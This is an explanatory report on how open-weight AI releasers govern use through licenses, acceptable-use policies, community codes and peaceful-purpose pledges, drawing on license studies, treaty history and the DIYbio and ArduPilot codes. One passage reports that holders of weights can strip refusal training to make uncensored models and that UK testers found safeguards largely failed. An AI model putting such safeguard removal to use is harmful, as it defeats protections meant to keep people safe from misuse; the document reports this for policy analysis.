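# Self-governance among open-weight AI developers, and whether peaceful-purpose pledges bind them

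## Open weights, the people who release them, and whom a pledge can bind

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The model's releaser is the company, group or individual that publishes them. Releasers in 2026 range from Alibaba, Meta and Amazon to hobbyists with a home computer, and none of them control what people do with the weights after release. Instead, they have license terms, codes of conduct, safety tests before release, rules on the sites that host the files, and public promises, most of which they adopted without being legally required to. Some of these contain a peaceful-purpose pledge, a stated commitment that a technology will not be used for war or weapons. Whether such a pledge binds anyone depends a good deal on what the releaser hands over and to whom.

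### What a releaser hands over

Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well, and they hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats them as the component that matters most for governance, because whoever has them can repurpose the model. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, are a download of about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

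Unlike open-weight developers, the developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send text to a server and get text back, so Anthropic can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards and retire the model. In 2026 it banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News noted in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

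On December 1, 2026, Amazon introduced Ergo, its first open-weight model, which customers can use through Amazon's cloud service or download from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). Once someone has downloaded the model, Amazon can't cut off their access the way it can with a cloud customer.

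People often call such models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI that requires detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Amazon published neither Ergo's training data nor its code, as International Business Times pointed out in *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, and according to Tom's Hardware, none of them met the data requirement. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives an example of a fully open project, OLMo, which the Seattle nonprofit Ai2 released with its data, training code and evaluation methods.

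The definition remains in dispute, and OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, considers the question unresolved. But the open-source tradition lets anyone use the work for any lawful purpose, which matters a lot for peaceful-purpose pledges. A license that forbids military use departs from that tradition, however much else the releaser publishes.

### Why a release cannot be undone

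AI Central observed that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. A developer that releases open weights cannot force users off a model this way. It can delete its own download page, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. In an early example, Meta shared the first Llama model in 2023 under a free, research-only license, and OpenUK recounts that the model leaked within a week.

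The releaser also cannot see what people do with the model. It may see a download count, but that does not show whether a user is a hospital or an army, and it is a poor measure of how much the model is used. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who builds and uses open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) warn that a large deployment can register as a single download if the user copies the weights to its own machines and never downloads them again. Automated software that repeatedly fetches the same file inflates the count.

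Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is part of the weights, so a user who holds them can reverse it and produce an uncensored model. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked at recent open releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards largely failed to impede AISI's testing. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

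Choices a developer makes before publication do affect the released model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to company figures reported by Metro Libre in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published version solves 81% of the problems on a hard security benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The reduction is real but not large, and a determined user could try to train the missing skill back in.

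Some large models require hardware that most people don't have, but this does little to prevent the uses that peaceful-purpose pledges rule out, because armed forces and their contractors are among those who can afford it. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialized chips, and Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's description of the model as open but not runnable by most people who have it. Other large models need less hardware. Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark runs on two desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

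Permanence is much of what users want from open weights, so it isn't simply a defect that a careful developer could engineer away. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw the model, which AISI counts as a benefit. The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further and calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. It also grants that anybody can retrain a downloaded model to hack, whatever its creator intended. Giving developers the power to recall a model would prevent such misuse, but users would no longer own the model.

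### Who releases models in 2026

Companies train most of the models that everyone else builds on. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 of the main open language models. Their American builders include Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi), Nvidia (Nemotron) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). There are more Chinese builders, including Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu, which now operates as Z.ai (GLM). The main European builder is the French company Mistral. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million.

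Several of these builders are start-ups, including Moonshot and Thinking Machines, the American company of the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, which released its Inkling models in 2026. Meta, long the company most identified with open weights, shipped a closed model in April 2026, and AI Central wrote of its exit from the field. By October, CNA reported that Meta had released an open-weight version of the same model. A company can evidently reverse its stance on openness twice within a year, and its promises about how its models are used may change too.

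Nonprofits play a smaller role. Besides Ai2, they include EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and published some of the first large open language models.

Hobbyists account for a large share of open-model downloads. Most of them publish derivative models, which they make by further training, merging or compressing somebody else's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's download history to sort the most popular models, including image and audio models, by the type of account that published them. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. In 2025, volunteer communities had about 10%, universities 9% and nonprofits 5%.

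The two studies seem to conflict only because they credit models to different parties. Lambert and Brand credit whoever built the original language model, which is nearly always a company. Longpre and colleagues credit the owner of the page the model was downloaded from, who is very often not the original developer. They describe a layer of intermediaries that train no large models themselves but repackage existing ones to run on ordinary machines. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. A mid-2026 Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day.

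### How close open models are to the closed frontier

A pledge about a weak model would hardly matter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open and closed models on a benchmark index that puts releases from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked up the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures leave out the leading laboratories' unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

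Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October. AISI found a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The models that ordinary people can run are further behind, because the leading open models need a rack of hardware. On Mozilla's chart, as Tom's Hardware reported it, the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip is 23 points below the top score. But a military user who can afford the hardware is only months behind the public frontier.

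### The instruments

Releasers and the people around them have five main tools for influencing what happens to a model.

- A license sets the terms on which others may use and copy the weights. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, puts no limit on purpose, while other licenses contain behavioral-use clauses that forbid particular uses.
- An acceptable use policy is a separate list of forbidden uses that a license makes part of itself by reference, as Amazon's license for Ergo does.
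- A community code is a set of norms that the members of a profession, project or forum agree to follow.
- A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise about its own conduct that no statute required when the developer made it.
- A hosting-site rule governs what people may upload to a platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, and lets the platform take a model down from its own pages.

Restrictions on use apply to fewer model downloads than the public debate might suggest. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with an acceptable use policy made up just under 10% of downloads in 2025, and models under licenses that don't restrict use made up 55%.

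### Four addressees of the same sentence

A pledge may address the releaser, the members of its community, the direct recipient of the model, or people further down the chain. The difference is easy to miss because the wording is often identical. Suppose a small company called Heron publishes a model that is good at reading aerial photographs, and the words "not for military use" appear somewhere near it.

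Suppose first that the words appear on Heron's blog as a statement of company policy. They then apply to Heron itself, which promises not to sell to a defense ministry or adapt the model for targeting, and to turn military customers away from its own paid service. Heron can keep this promise completely because it controls its own contracts, but it can drop the promise next year without anyone's consent. The promise also doesn't restrain rivals. Özcan and colleagues see this weakness in voluntary safety practice generally, because one company can freely publish a kind of model that another has judged too dangerous to release.

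If the same sentence appears in the code of an association to which Heron's engineers belong, it applies to members, whoever employs them. An engineer who leaves to build targeting software with the model may lose membership, invitations and the good opinion of colleagues, which can hurt in a small field. But an engineer who never joined has nothing to lose, and a member can resign.

If Heron writes the pledge into its license, the terms apply to anyone who gets the model from Heron. A drone maker that downloads the weights from Heron's page and uses them to pick targets has broken the license, so Heron has a grievance against a particular company. But Heron first has to find out, and the weights contain nothing that would alert it. It may not know who downloaded them. Some releasers require people to accept conditions or share their details before downloading, but such gated models account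 for under 4% of downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues' figures.

In the last case, the license stays the same while copies of the model spread over time. A hobbyist compresses Heron's model to fit a laptop and uploads it under a new name, without the license file. Somebody else merges that version with another model, and a defense contractor downloads the result. Heron has kept the promise on its blog to the letter, but the contractor has never dealt with Heron and may never have seen the sentence. A releaser can try to bind such distant users by adding a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. This works only if everyone along the way complies, and here the hobbyist did not.

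The contractor's position is not unusual. Repackagers supplied more than a fifth of recent downloads, so many users get their model from someone other than its maker. They often get it without any terms. Longpre and colleagues found that models with no documented license accounted for 31% of downloads in 2025.

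## How use restrictions in model licenses work

The hobbyist who uploaded Heron's model without its license file broke a chain of restrictions that AI researchers and lawyers had designed. Their Responsible AI License (RAIL) combines a list of forbidden uses with a flow-down clause, which carries those restrictions over to later recipients. There is also an open variant, OpenRAIL. According to *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by the RAIL Initiative, the volunteer group that promotes these licenses, the releaser of an OpenRAIL model charges nothing and lets recipients relicense it as they like, provided the same restrictions apply to whatever they pass on. A good example is the OpenRAIL-M license (M for model) from BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM.

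### What the license grants and forbids

The license first gives anyone who obtains the model a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free copyright license to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute it, along with a patent license to use and sell it.

The terms also apply to derivatives of the model. These include fine-tuned copies, which have been trained further for a particular task, and separate models trained on the original model's output to perform similarly. A company could therefore fall under the license without copying any weights. Offering the model as an online service also counts as distribution.

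In return, recipients accept Attachment A, a list of 13 forbidden uses. These include breaking any law, exploiting minors, spreading verifiable falsehoods to harm others, harassing people, impersonating people without their consent, discriminating, giving medical advice, and producing information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes.

The restricted uses listed in OpenRAIL licenses do not include war or weapons. The ban on uses that harm people because of their behavior or personal characteristics might cover software that selects human targets by their behavior, and the ban on unlawful use would cover an unlawful attack. But an army that used an OpenRAIL model to plan its logistics would have a good argument that it had not violated the license. An OpenRAIL license contains a peaceful-purpose pledge only if whoever releases the model adds one, as Meta and DeepSeek did in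 their own licenses.

Other developers have edited the list freely. According to the RAIL Initiative, the Stable Diffusion version of the license dropped two of BigScience's restrictions, the ban on undisclosed machine-generated content and the ban on impersonation, including deepfakes. These look like two of the most relevant restrictions for an image generator. BigCode, a sister project of BigScience that built the code-writing model StarCoder, added a ban on malware to its OpenRAIL-M license and narrowed the medical clause to cover only advice meant to replace a professional's.

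Unlike a notice on a website, an OpenRAIL license has a flow-down clause, which requires people who share the model to pass on its use restrictions. Anyone who passes on BigScience's model or a derivative must write the forbidden uses into their own agreement as "an enforceable provision", tell recipients about them, and provide a copy of the original license. They must also require their own users to comply. They can replace the other terms, and the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* confirms that any type of license is allowed if it includes the use restrictions. BigCode's version is looser because it lets people substitute a similar set of restrictions that accomplishes the same purpose. This is convenient for companies with their own legal templates, but the wording could change as the model is passed on several times.

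### What happens on breach

The BigScience license has few terms for enforcing its use restrictions. The licensor reserves the right to restrict usage that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise", and recipients must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms make sense for a model on a server, but not for downloaded weights. The only clause that ends anyone's rights takes away the patent license of a recipient who files a patent suit over the model. There is no similar clause for a recipient who uses the model to harass people, and the copyright grant is irrevocable.

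A licensor could still go to court. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, the paper that made the case for these licenses, describe two kinds of claim. The licensor can sue for breach of contract, or for infringement of intellectual property, on the theory that nobody ever had permission for the forbidden use. BigScience's grant is "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, which helps the infringement theory without settling it. BigCode's drafters were more careful. Their license makes compliance with the forbidden-use list a condition of the grant, omits the word "irrevocable", and declares itself both a license and a contract. (Whether anyone owns a copyright in weights is a separate problem, and infringement claims depend on it.)

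It is also unclear who could sue over a violation. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out that the flow-down clause requires recipients to make the restrictions enforceable, but doesn't require them to enforce the restrictions or say who could. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. Mitchell says he doesn't know whether the victim or BigScience could sue, whether the company would have to, or whether BigScience could sue the company if it didn't.

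Stronger licenses can be written. Mitchell sketches one that would require downstream developers to enforce its terms and report suspected violations upstream, and would let people harmed by an abuse sue over it. That right to sue could matter a lot for a peaceful-purpose pledge, because a small developer that releases a model has little money to sue a defense contractor and may not want to.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the breach. Where violations are hard to see, Contractor and colleagues suggest annual audits or usage reports. These could work with a paying customer but hardly with someone who downloads the model anonymously. Software that scans code can detect that a program uses a restricted model, but McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) point out in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that it is much worse at detecting what the program is for.

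### Where the clause drops out

Suppose Heron releases its aerial-photograph model under BigScience's terms, with an added line against military use. A forestry start-up fine-tunes the model to recognize storm damage and publishes the result with Heron's list of banned uses attached, as required. A programmer then builds a free mapping tool around the start-up's model and puts the code on GitHub under the MIT license. A defense contractor installs the tool, sees that its license permits any use, and starts mapping bomb damage.

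A programmer might release a tool under the MIT license that fetches an OpenRAIL model from Hugging Face by name, without telling users about the model's use restrictions. The OpenRAIL text obliges anyone with users to require those users to comply with the restrictions, which this programmer hasn't done. The programmer may not see a problem, because the MIT license covers only the programmer's own code and the tool doesn't include the model itself.

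This is the normal case. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to licenses from dataset to model to application. They collected metadata for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, picked the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, and searched GitHub for Python code that mentions them. To exclude programs that only name a model in a comment, they parsed each file and checked it against 11,000 code patterns that show a model being run. That left 136,375 repositories, whose license files they scanned and sorted into categories. One category, "ML licenses", covers licenses written for machine learning, which typically contain use restrictions.

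In 0.4% of the links from a model with a machine learning (ML) license to an application, the application also had an ML license. Across all license types, 35.5% of model-to-application links (128,568 of 362,424) conflicted with the model's terms. In 85% of those conflicts, the model had an ML license and the application had a permissive one.

The 35.5% rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against a European Commission compatibility table, which they criticize for omitting AI-specific terms, the rate was only 3.2%. They also compare license labels, so a developer who explains the restrictions in a manual but not in a license file would probably count as having dropped them. Some of these developers may not have broken any contract. The 0.4% figure is harder to dismiss because it measures how often the next user would find the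 restriction where people look for licenses.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives a slightly higher figure. It traced 232,270 chains from dataset to application and found that ML licenses carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases where every link had a known license. The higher figure probably doesn't reflect an improvement, because the sample covers only models with declared training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Even carefully drafted restrictions are often lost. Of the 321 applications with a declared license that were built on StarCoder, which has BigCode's carefully drafted license, 314 lack its restrictions.

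Carelessness explains a good part of this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of 124,278 supply chains by the same researchers, found that over 96% of permissively labeled datasets and models lacked the full license text that even those undemanding licenses require. But terms can survive the last step, from model to application, when programmers are used to them. Copyleft licenses, which require people to share their modifications on the same terms, survived it 39% of the time in the study by Jewitt and colleagues. Programmers have decades of practice with copyleft and tools that warn them about it, but they have neither for use restrictions.

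Neither tracing study follows a license from a base model to the models fine-tuned from it, which is the step the start-up takes in the example. The clause seems to do better at that step, judging by how it spread.

### How many models have such clauses

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted 174,163 model repositories with a license on Hugging Face in January 2024. RAIL licenses accounted for 24.0% of them, up from 1% in September 2022. Much of the growth came from a few well-known models and their many derivatives, especially image generators. In the 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Of those licensed models, 12.1% had RAIL licenses and 61.5% had open-source ones.

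The percentage appears to have halved, and the two figures at least have the same denominator, since both papers must be counting only licensed models. If the 2025 figures referred to all 1.7 million models, 61.5% would be over a million, which is more than the number of models that had any license.

The categories match less well. The 2024 count listed Meta's Llama 2 license separately, although it also restricts use. By its own account, the 2025 paper treats all licenses with behavioral-use clauses alike, but its 12.1% is well below what Jewitt and colleagues found at about the same time for their broader ML category, so the 12.1% may leave out licenses like Llama's.

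| Count | Models with a license | What counts as restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, January 2024 | 174,163 | RAIL licenses | 24.0% |
| The same, with Llama 2 added | 174,163 | RAIL and Llama 2 licenses | 26.0% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, April 2025 | 605,367 | All ML licenses | 19.0% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | About 650,000 | RAIL licenses, perhaps some others | 12.1% |

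The share fell by between a quarter and a half on either reading, but the number of models rose from 41,700 to roughly 79,000 even on the narrow count. This is why McDuff and colleagues can describe adoption as increasing.

Fine-tuned models tend to inherit the license of their base model, so part of the drop may reflect a switch to base models with permissive licenses.

McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could assemble a license from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to produce 308 licenses. They chose clauses on activities that risk death or bodily harm least often, and clauses on warfare were also unpopular. The researchers think that developers of text generators find such uses hard to imagine, and expect more interest as robotics grows. That fits one of their 2024 interviews, in which a roboticist wanted terms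 against the destruction of people and property because existing licenses had none. The website's visitors were self-selected, so their licenses are weak evidence about developers in general, but they do suggest that people who care enough to write use restrictions mostly have fake news and malware in mind rather than warfare.

### The quarrel over purpose

Contractor and colleagues saw licenses as a middle course for developers worried about misuse, who could otherwise publish a model without limits or withhold it, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2. They argued that ethical guidelines were unenforceable and legislation was slow, while a license let the people who knew a model's weaknesses restrict its use accordingly. One of their sample clauses bars a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States from forecasting anywhere else.

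They also expected restrictions to work without lawsuits. Large organizations have lawyers review the license of every tool, and those lawyers would rather avoid a risky tool than litigate. This is plausible for a big defense contractor, which has more to lose than a hobbyist, but it is an argument rather than a measured effect. It also works only if the restriction is still attached when the lawyers look.

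The open-source tradition rejects use restrictions on principle, and the Open Source Initiative's definition bars licenses from discriminating against fields of endeavor, such as defense. The Free Software Foundation called RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical in an April 2026 post, as reported in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. According to the summary that the blogger wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, anyone who wants software to reduce social injustice should oppose limits on its use.

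The foundation is right that these licenses are, by definition, not free-software licenses, and McDuff and colleagues don't dispute it. They use the name OpenRAIL to distinguish them from free-software licenses, and they present use clauses as optional for developers. To conclude that the clauses are also unethical, one has to think that denying a user any freedom is wrong, including the freedom to harass someone.

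The practical objections to use restrictions are more troublesome. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* raises doubts about enforcement and about the growing number of incompatible licenses, and relays an argument by John Weitzmann of Wikimedia that use restrictions don't work. For example, a developer who builds on code under the GPL, a common copyleft license, may be unable to add use restrictions because the GPL forbids extra conditions.

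Broad clauses can also restrict harmless users. In yjernite's thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher complained that the duty to disclose machine-written text would affect the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking prose. Vague clauses can fail to restrict harmful users. Contractor and colleagues cite a well-known software license that requires people to use the program "for Good, not Evil", and concede that most users can convince themselves that they comply. A clause that merely said "peaceful purposes" would have the same problem, since most defense ministries consider their purposes peaceful.

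Mitchell answers the charge of ineffectiveness by arguing that terms that sometimes fail can still be worth having, because a credible legal threat deters some people. That seems right, but the argument supports precise clauses with a clear enforcer, which BigScience's license doesn't provide.

### OpenMDW, a license without a list

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many large open-source projects, has taken the opposite approach with its OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) license. Its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) criticizes some existing model licenses for excluding groups of users or use cases, and older software licenses for fitting AI models badly. A release may contain weights, documentation, data and code, and a license written for source code may not clearly cover them all. OpenMDW covers whatever the releaser chooses to publish. As TechTarget's *A legal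 minefield* explains, it defines which rights recipients get but does not specify what the releaser must share.

The license allows any use, so a defense contractor has the same rights as a hospital. Recipients generally have to keep the license and notices when they pass the material on, but they don't have to publish their modifications. Amazon and Meta helped develop the license, although both have also released models with acceptable use policies.

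With the release of OpenMDW 1.1 on May 28, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use the license for future releases of four model families, including Isaac GR00T for robots. In robotics, where McDuff and colleagues expected clauses on bodily harm to become common, a major developer has therefore chosen a license without them. The American developer Arcee AI reports in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that it has also moved its whole Trinity family to the license.

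In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the OpenMDW license. Its submission, Dolan's *For Approval*, affirms that the license doesn't discriminate against fields of endeavor. In a reply, the lawyer Pamela Chestek objected on other grounds, warning that a licensor could terminate the license at whim and that a user might lose an entire business as a result (Chestek, 2026). BigScience's license, by contrast, gives the licensor no power to terminate it when users break its use rules.

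### Joining the card, the policy and the license

Some developers release a model under a permissive license and publish a separate policy restricting its use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that this doesn't work because the license usually prevails when the two conflict. The Apache 2.0 license grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution, so a policy that forbids some uses contradicts it. The paper's main example is Alibaba's Qwen, which has a usage policy. Most Qwen models are under Apache 2.0, and their model cards, the description pages on Hugging Face, don't mention the policy.

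The researchers examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card and 85% had an explicit license, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. They propose to design the three documents together:

- The model card would state which earlier models shaped this one, how the developer trained its safety behavior, and how that behavior held up in tests.
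- The acceptable use policy would follow a standard template, so that users don't face a different list from every company.
- The license would be one written for open-weight models, with the policy built in as a binding term.

This would remove the contradiction in Qwen's case and give the first recipient fair notice. It would help less in the case of the defense contractor with the mapping tool. StarCoder's license already included its restrictions, and nearly all the applications dropped them anyway.

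For that step, Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licenses of upstream models next to a program's own license and to warn when they conflict. Their 2025 prototype could suggest a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so most of the mislabeling looks fixable. A correct label wouldn't stop the contractor from using the tool, but its lawyers could read the terms, and it could no longer claim ignorance of them. For releasers who need more than a label, Jewitt and colleagues recommend signed contracts or gated downloads, though these sacrifice some of the openness that made the model attractive.

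## Community codes that promise peaceful use

A community code addresses the people who make a technology, unlike a license, which addresses those who receive it. Two hobbyist groups, one in biology and one in drones, wrote peaceful-purpose pledges into their codes well before open-weight language models became useful to armies, so their experience gives some evidence of how such pledges work. Neither group could rely on a settled meaning of "peaceful", which governments have argued about since the 1950s.

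### What "peaceful purposes" means

International lawyers read "peaceful use" in two ways. The strict reading is "non-military", which would bar an army from operating even an unarmed spy satellite. The loose reading is "non-aggressive", which lets armed forces do whatever the United Nations Charter allows, including defending their country.

The United States first promoted the strict reading and later the loose one. Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, recounts that in January 1957 the US proposed devoting outer space to peaceful and scientific purposes. For the next few years, the main powers in the disarmament talks all understood this as a ban on military uses. By 1960, the US had launched Corona, a spy satellite that such a ban would have outlawed. In 1962 the US delegate, Senator Albert Gore, told a UN committee that peaceful meant "non-aggressive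 and beneficial", and that no workable line separated military from non-military uses.

Persoz argues that the loose reading of "peaceful" leaves the principle empty, because the UN Charter already prohibits aggression. The loose reading also makes the phrase easy to adopt. For example, War on the Rocks quotes a 2020 doctrine document in which the US Space Force, a military branch, accepts that the use of space is for peaceful purposes.

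A treaty can rule out a loose reading of "peaceful" by specifying what it bans. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), in the United Nations treaty series, reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, maneuvers and weapons tests. Soldiers may still take part in scientific research. Observers from the main member countries may inspect any part of Antarctica at any time, and all stations must be open to them. Governments must announce expeditions in advance, along with any military personnel or equipment they plan to bring.

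The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies similar bans to the Moon and other celestial bodies. Countries may visit each other's stations there, but only on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. In orbit, where the military satellites are, the treaty prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction but gives nobody the right to inspect. Persoz thinks the superpowers kept the peaceful-purposes clause from covering orbit because too many countries would have read it as a ban on all military activity.

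In *Peaceful Purposes*, a set of short essays by Cesari, Blount and Salmeri for the International Institute of Space Law, Salmeri finds universal agreement that the Outer Space Treaty bans even defensive military activity on celestial bodies. There, the treaty accompanies the phrase "peaceful purposes" with a list of forbidden activities. Blount writes that the meaning of the broader principle of peaceful use is still disputed, although nearly every UN resolution on space repeats it.

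The Antarctic Treaty backs its promise of peaceful use with a list of forbidden activities and with inspections of bases, which stay in one place. A developer who wanted an equally firm pledge for an open-weight model could copy the list but not the inspections, because copies of the model can run on servers that the developer doesn't know about.

### The DIYbio drafts of 2011

DIYbio.org is a network for people who practice biology outside universities and companies, often in shared community labs. According to its page *Codes*, it held two congresses in 2011 to write an "aspirational" code of ethics. The first met in May at the London School of Economics, with participants from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland. The second met in July in San Francisco, with members of six North American groups, including Genspace in Brooklyn and BioCurious in Mountain View.

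The North American and European DIYbio congresses each produced a short list of principles. Both lists include transparency, safe practices and public education. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) states, "Biotechnology should only be used for peaceful purposes." The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) uses "must" instead of "should" and adds that members remain accountable for their actions and for upholding the code.

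The European wording is firmer, but this probably makes little practical difference. Neither draft defines "peaceful", names anyone to hear complaints or provides for a penalty. Suppose a hobbyist engineers bacteria that glow near buried explosives and gives them to an army's mine-clearing unit. This violates the principle only on the strict reading, and neither draft indicates which reading is intended. The North American draft also invites groups to adapt it, so a local lab could drop the peaceful-purposes line.

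DIYbio never merged the two drafts, and its page *Code of Ethics* confirms that nobody has formally revised either since 2011. The page presents them as the movement's founding governance documents.

In March 2016, members of the DIYbio mailing list discussed whether such codes bind anyone. A critic complained that a campaign by Josiah Zayner, whose company the ODIN sells gene-editing kits to amateurs, did not seem to comply with the DIYbio code. In the thread, Koeng's *Governance* (2016), a member named Pieter replied that the ODIN embodied DIYbio far better than the 2011 code did. The critic also argued that rules work only if people develop and agree on them together. Pieter agreed, but thought this counted against the code, since five years later there were many "non-open, non-peaceful and non-modest projects" whose members had evidently not agreed to it.

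This is one person's post in a short thread, so it can't show what the whole movement thought. But Pieter identified a real weakness. Delegates from a few groups consented to the drafts in 2011, and people who took up the hobby later never had to consent.

### ArduPilot's developer code

ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software for drones, airplanes, boats, ground vehicles and submarines. Hobbyists started the project in 2007, and its users now include companies, researchers and armed forces. ArduPilot (2018) dates the first version of its Developer Code of Conduct to January 2, 2018. Joining the development team means accepting the code, which avoids the problem Pieter raised.

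Much of the ArduPilot code of conduct comes from the Contributor Covenant, a template that many software projects use for rules against harassment. ArduPilot's developers added rules about weapons. Members pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". They also pledge to try to understand the purpose of development work if they have reason to think that the vehicle may serve as a weapon. Without this second pledge, a developer could keep the first by not asking. The code's list of unacceptable behavior includes modifying ArduPilot to support weaponization, and knowingly designing, testing or using weaponized systems that run on it.

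The code similarly bars members from knowingly assisting projects in which ArduPilot would control vehicles that carry people, because the software is not certified for controlling human lives.

"Weaponization" is much clearer than "peaceful purposes", but it still has gray areas. A drone that delivers blood to a military hospital is not a weapon, so a member could presumably help with it. An unarmed drone that finds targets for artillery is harder to classify. Heron's aerial-photograph model would raise the same problem, because it could pick out targets without being part of any weapon. A pledge for AI models would therefore have to name targeting and intelligence work to rule them out.

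The code's rules on weapons and piloted aircraft apply at all times, while its rules against harassment apply only in the project's own spaces and wherever somebody represents the project in public. A contributor who fits warheads to ArduPilot drones in a day job at a defense company therefore breaks the code, even if the company has never contacted the project.

Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the official software, can reject a violator's work or ban the person temporarily or permanently. Anyone can report a violation by email, and the team has to investigate it and protect the reporter's confidentiality. Maintainers who don't enforce the code of conduct in good faith may face consequences. But a banned contributor can still download ArduPilot and use it for anything, because the software's license doesn't require users to follow the code of conduct.

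That license is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which forbids extra conditions such as a ban on military use. Users could remove any such condition, according to the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses*. Replacing the license would also be difficult, because many people have contributed code and presumably hold the copyright in their parts. Even if they all agreed to new terms, the public would keep its rights to the existing versions.

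ArduPilot's code of conduct restricts only the help its developers will give, and leaves users free to run the program as they wish. It is therefore compatible with the free-software movement's opposition to use restrictions, which the movement's founder, Richard Stallman, defends in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*.

### The strike of June 2025

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb. Each drone had its own remote pilot, who controlled it through the Russian mobile phone network. The drones ran on ArduPilot, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

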